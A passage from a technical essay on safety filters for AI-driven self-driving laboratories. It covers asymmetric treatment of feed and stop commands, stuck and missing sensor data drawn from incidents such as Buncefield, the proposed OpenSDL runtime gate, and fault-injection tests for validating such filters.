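where λ is the rate of false trips per thermometer, β the share with a common cause, and t the repair time. With β at 5%, a false stop occurs only about every 9,600 hours. The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?* notes that IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function. A laboratory filter could have a similar limit.

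### Adding reagent takes more evidence than stopping the pump

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 applies to a command that could make the process more dangerous. If the filter wrongly passes a feed command, the reagent can't be pumped back out, whereas wrongly delaying one usually loses a few minutes. For a command to stop the pump, wrongly blocking it is the worse error because that could cause an accident, so the filter should pass a stop command even if every sensor has failed. Similarly, the Bayer interlocks prevented the feed valve from opening but not from closing.

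Whether a command reduces the danger depends on the chemistry. Cooling removes heat but lets reagent accumulate during a feed, and switching off the stirrer removes a small source of heat but may let the liquids separate. In the running example, a safer sequence is to stop the pump, keep the stirrer on and then cool the vessel. Once the feed has stopped, cooling cannot increase the accumulation.

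Heating needs the same caution as feeding. The University of Chicago's *Two Hot Plate Incidents* (2021) describes two 2017 laboratory accidents involving working probes. In one, two identical hotplates stood side by side, and someone put the wrong probe into an oil bath. The bath heated past its 120 °C setting, the cap of a pressure vessel burst, and the vapour caught fire. In the other, the probe was in a vial of oil inside a sand bath. By the time the oil reached the 80 °C setting, the sand was at about 140 °C.

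The hotplate's built-in cut-off may not prevent such a fire. The University of Minnesota's *Dangers of: Hot Plates* (2021) gives factory cut-off settings of 360 to 550 °C, while the oils used in heating baths have flash points of 180 to 320 °C.

A filter can check that the heat is reaching the probe. A 100 W heater should warm the contents of the running example by about 6 K in the first minute. If the reading does not change, the filter should switch the heater off instead of letting the temperature controller add more heat. This check would probably have revealed the swapped probe. In the sand bath, the reading did rise, so the filter would also have had to compare the rate of rise with the expected rate.

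### Missing data are not safe data

A filter that acts only when a reading exceeds a limit will do nothing if the reading is missing or stuck at the last safe value. *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes how a stuck reading contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005.

A pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. At 3:05 a.m. the level gauge's reading stopped rising, although the tank continued to fill. The gauge had three alarms, but none sounded because the reading stayed below their thresholds. Without them, nothing alerted the control room staff, who normally worked by responding to alarms. An independent switch that should have closed the inlet valves also failed. Petrol overflowed from 5:37 a.m. and the vapour exploded at about 6:01 a.m., injuring more than 40 people.

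The depot's software could have detected the frozen gauge. The European Commission Joint Research Centre describes a function that compared the intended and measured movement of the level and could raise an alarm if they differed. The function was apparently not set up correctly for that tank, and operators had not been using it properly. On one filling line they instead used an alarm clock, a crude method that did not depend on the gauge. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, staff set the clock from the empty space in a tank and the filling rate because they could not trust the gauges.

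According to EHS Today's *CSB: Multiple Deficiencies Led to 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*, a monitor for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, was out of service during the accident at Bayer. Emergency staff presumed that it was working and claimed that the accident had released none of the gas.

Missing data can be evidence of danger, because an excursion can push a reading off its scale, as happened at the dye factory. If a reading disappears in 20% of excursions but only 1% of other runs, a missing reading raises the probability of an excursion from the earlier 0.1% to about 2%, far above the threshold for stopping.

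This policy also has a drawback. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) points out that systems designed to shut down after a component failure or a power loss tend to stop unnecessarily. A filter can limit these stops by tolerating short gaps in its readings and, for longer gaps, using the fallback that assumes nothing has reacted. A broken cable early in the run would then not stop the feed at once.

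### The OpenSDL proposal

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes applying several of these principles to laboratory software. It describes OpenSDL, a system that connects AI models to laboratory instruments, and a runtime gate that checks commands. The gate is called Safe-SDL, like the framework discussed earlier, but the paper describes its treatment of sensor data in more detail.

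Each measurement carries its unit, sampling time, calibration version and a quality flag. The software marks missing and outdated values, and keeps the mark when it fills the gap by interpolation. An AI model or a safety check can therefore distinguish a real reading of 60 °C from an interpolated value.

The gate includes a monitor based on signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that must hold over a period of time. The example in the paper requires the measured temperature to stay below a limit, the robot's contact force to stay below another, and the robot to keep a minimum distance from glassware. To compare these, the monitor divides each remaining margin by a fixed scale and takes the smallest:

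margin = min[(T_crit − T) / s_T, (F_max − F) / s_F, (d − d_safe) / s_d]

Suppose the temperature is 90 °C, the limit is 100 °C and the scale is 20 K, so the temperature margin is 0.5. If the force margin is 0.4 and the distance margin is 0.3, the overall margin is the smallest of the three, 0.3. With a required minimum of 0.1, the gate can pass the command. If the temperature rises to 99 °C, the overall margin falls to 0.05 and the gate blocks the command.

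The gate also blocks pending commands if a safety input is invalid or out of date, or if a device stops sending its regular heartbeat signal. It then starts a safe response that the laboratory configured in advance. Monitoring continues while a reaction is heating or cooling, even when the AI model has no command to give. Until the required period ends, the result remains undecided, and a prediction does not count as proof that the rest will be safe. When the AI model has low confidence or the data are old, the proposal is to allow only reading, ask a person to confirm, or reduce operations to a safer level.

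These rules handle missing data well, but a thermometer that has drifted by 5 K can still have a good quality flag. The example formula also limits the measured temperature, not T_cf, so it would not detect a stalled reaction. The format could include a limit on T_cf, but the laboratory would first need to estimate the accumulation. Zhang and colleagues write that complete sensor failures and unknown reactions require safe termination.

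Most of the proposal is not yet in use in the laboratory. The team has built a control engine, connections to devices and a database that logs commands, device events and raw data. It has not yet trained the AI model or tested the safety gate on hardware. The current database timestamps data when they arrive, so old data can look recent. The planned version will also record the device's own time.

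The team has designed a benchmark called L3-Bench to evaluate the complete system. It measures safety in four ways: how often operations violate a limit, how many dangerous actions the gate intercepts, how many normal actions it wrongly blocks, and how long the system takes to reach a safe state after a failure. The planned faults include displaced containers, slipping grippers, communication timeouts and overheating. Separate tests vary measurement noise and delay, mainly to find out how well the AI model adapts. Neither the planned faults nor these tests include a sensor that slowly drifts or freezes at a plausible value.

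*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that laboratory instruments drift and calls for benchmarks that measure robustness to drift. For a filter that acts on a state estimate, drift matters at least as much as a slipping gripper.

### A test with deliberate sensor faults

Ordinary operation is a poor test of a safety filter. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a laboratory more autonomy after it has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. But if real excursions occur in 0.1% of runs, a laboratory has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without one, and its record would be perfect even if the filter could not detect excursions.

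Fault injection avoids the wait by causing faults on purpose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, the condition that triggers it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should cause. That work puts the faults into a vehicle's high-level commands, but the same description suits laboratory sensors. These faults would test a filter for the running example:

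| Fault | Trigger | Severity and duration | Expected hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket thermometer freezes | Ten minutes into the feed, as the reaction stalls | To the end of the run | True T_cf passes 100 °C nine minutes later |
| Thermometer in the contents drifts upwards | Start of the feed | 0.1 K per minute for 40 minutes | Filter overestimates the heat released |
| Spectrometer results arrive late with current timestamps | A random time during the feed | Ten minutes late, to the end of the run | Estimate leaves out up to 30 kJ of feed |
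| Probe comes out of the liquid | While the vessel is heating | Five minutes | Controller overheats the contents |
| Log records solvent that never arrived | Before the feed | Heat capacity is 20% lower than recorded | T_cf reaches 110 °C when the filter calculates 100 °C |

The frozen jacket thermometer is a hard case because it hides the jacket warming that would normally reveal the stalled reaction. After nine minutes, the filter would calculate a T_cf of about 77 °C when the true value was 100 °C.

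The test can replace the dangerous reaction with an inert liquid in the vessel and an electric heater that releases heat as the reaction would. The pump delivers a harmless liquid into a separate bottle, and a test computer calculates how much reagent would have accumulated. It can then calculate the true T_cf, which the filter has to estimate. Software can alter most of the sensor signals, but someone should lift the probe out of the liquid to test the probe itself.

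Some runs should have a stalled reaction and healthy sensors, and others should have no fault at all. The normal runs need warm-ups, changes of stirrer speed and changes of target temperature, since such events often cause false alarms. The test computer should choose the time and severity of each fault at random, within limits that the team fixes in advance. Three results then describe the filter:

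- **Missed hazards:** the share of hazardous runs in which the true T_cf exceeds 100 °C.
- **False stops:** the share of runs without a fault or hazard in which the filter stops the feed. Stops caused by a harmless sensor fault belong in a separate count.
- **Time to a safe state:** the time from the start of the fault until the pump has stopped and the jacket is no warmer than the contents.

The average time to a safe state is not enough, because one slow response can cause an accident. For the frozen thermometer, the slowest response must take less than nine minutes. An overall intervention rate is also not enough, because it does not distinguish necessary interventions from needless ones. This limitation applies to the 3.2% intervention rate that Yang and colleagues report for LabGuard in their simulated pouring task, where successful runs rose from 10% to 40%.

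The laboratory should count complete runs, as in L3-Bench, because hundreds of commands in one run with the same faulty thermometer are not independent tests. If the filter misses no hazards in 59 runs with one type of fault, its true miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs. At 40 minutes each, 59 runs take 39 hours, so a laboratory could test all five faults at the 5% level in just over eight days of continuous operation. It could try many more combinations in simulation first.

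After the test, someone has to confirm that every sensor is sending its real signal to the filter again. The independent switch at Buncefield had a lever for periodic tests and needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch after a test.
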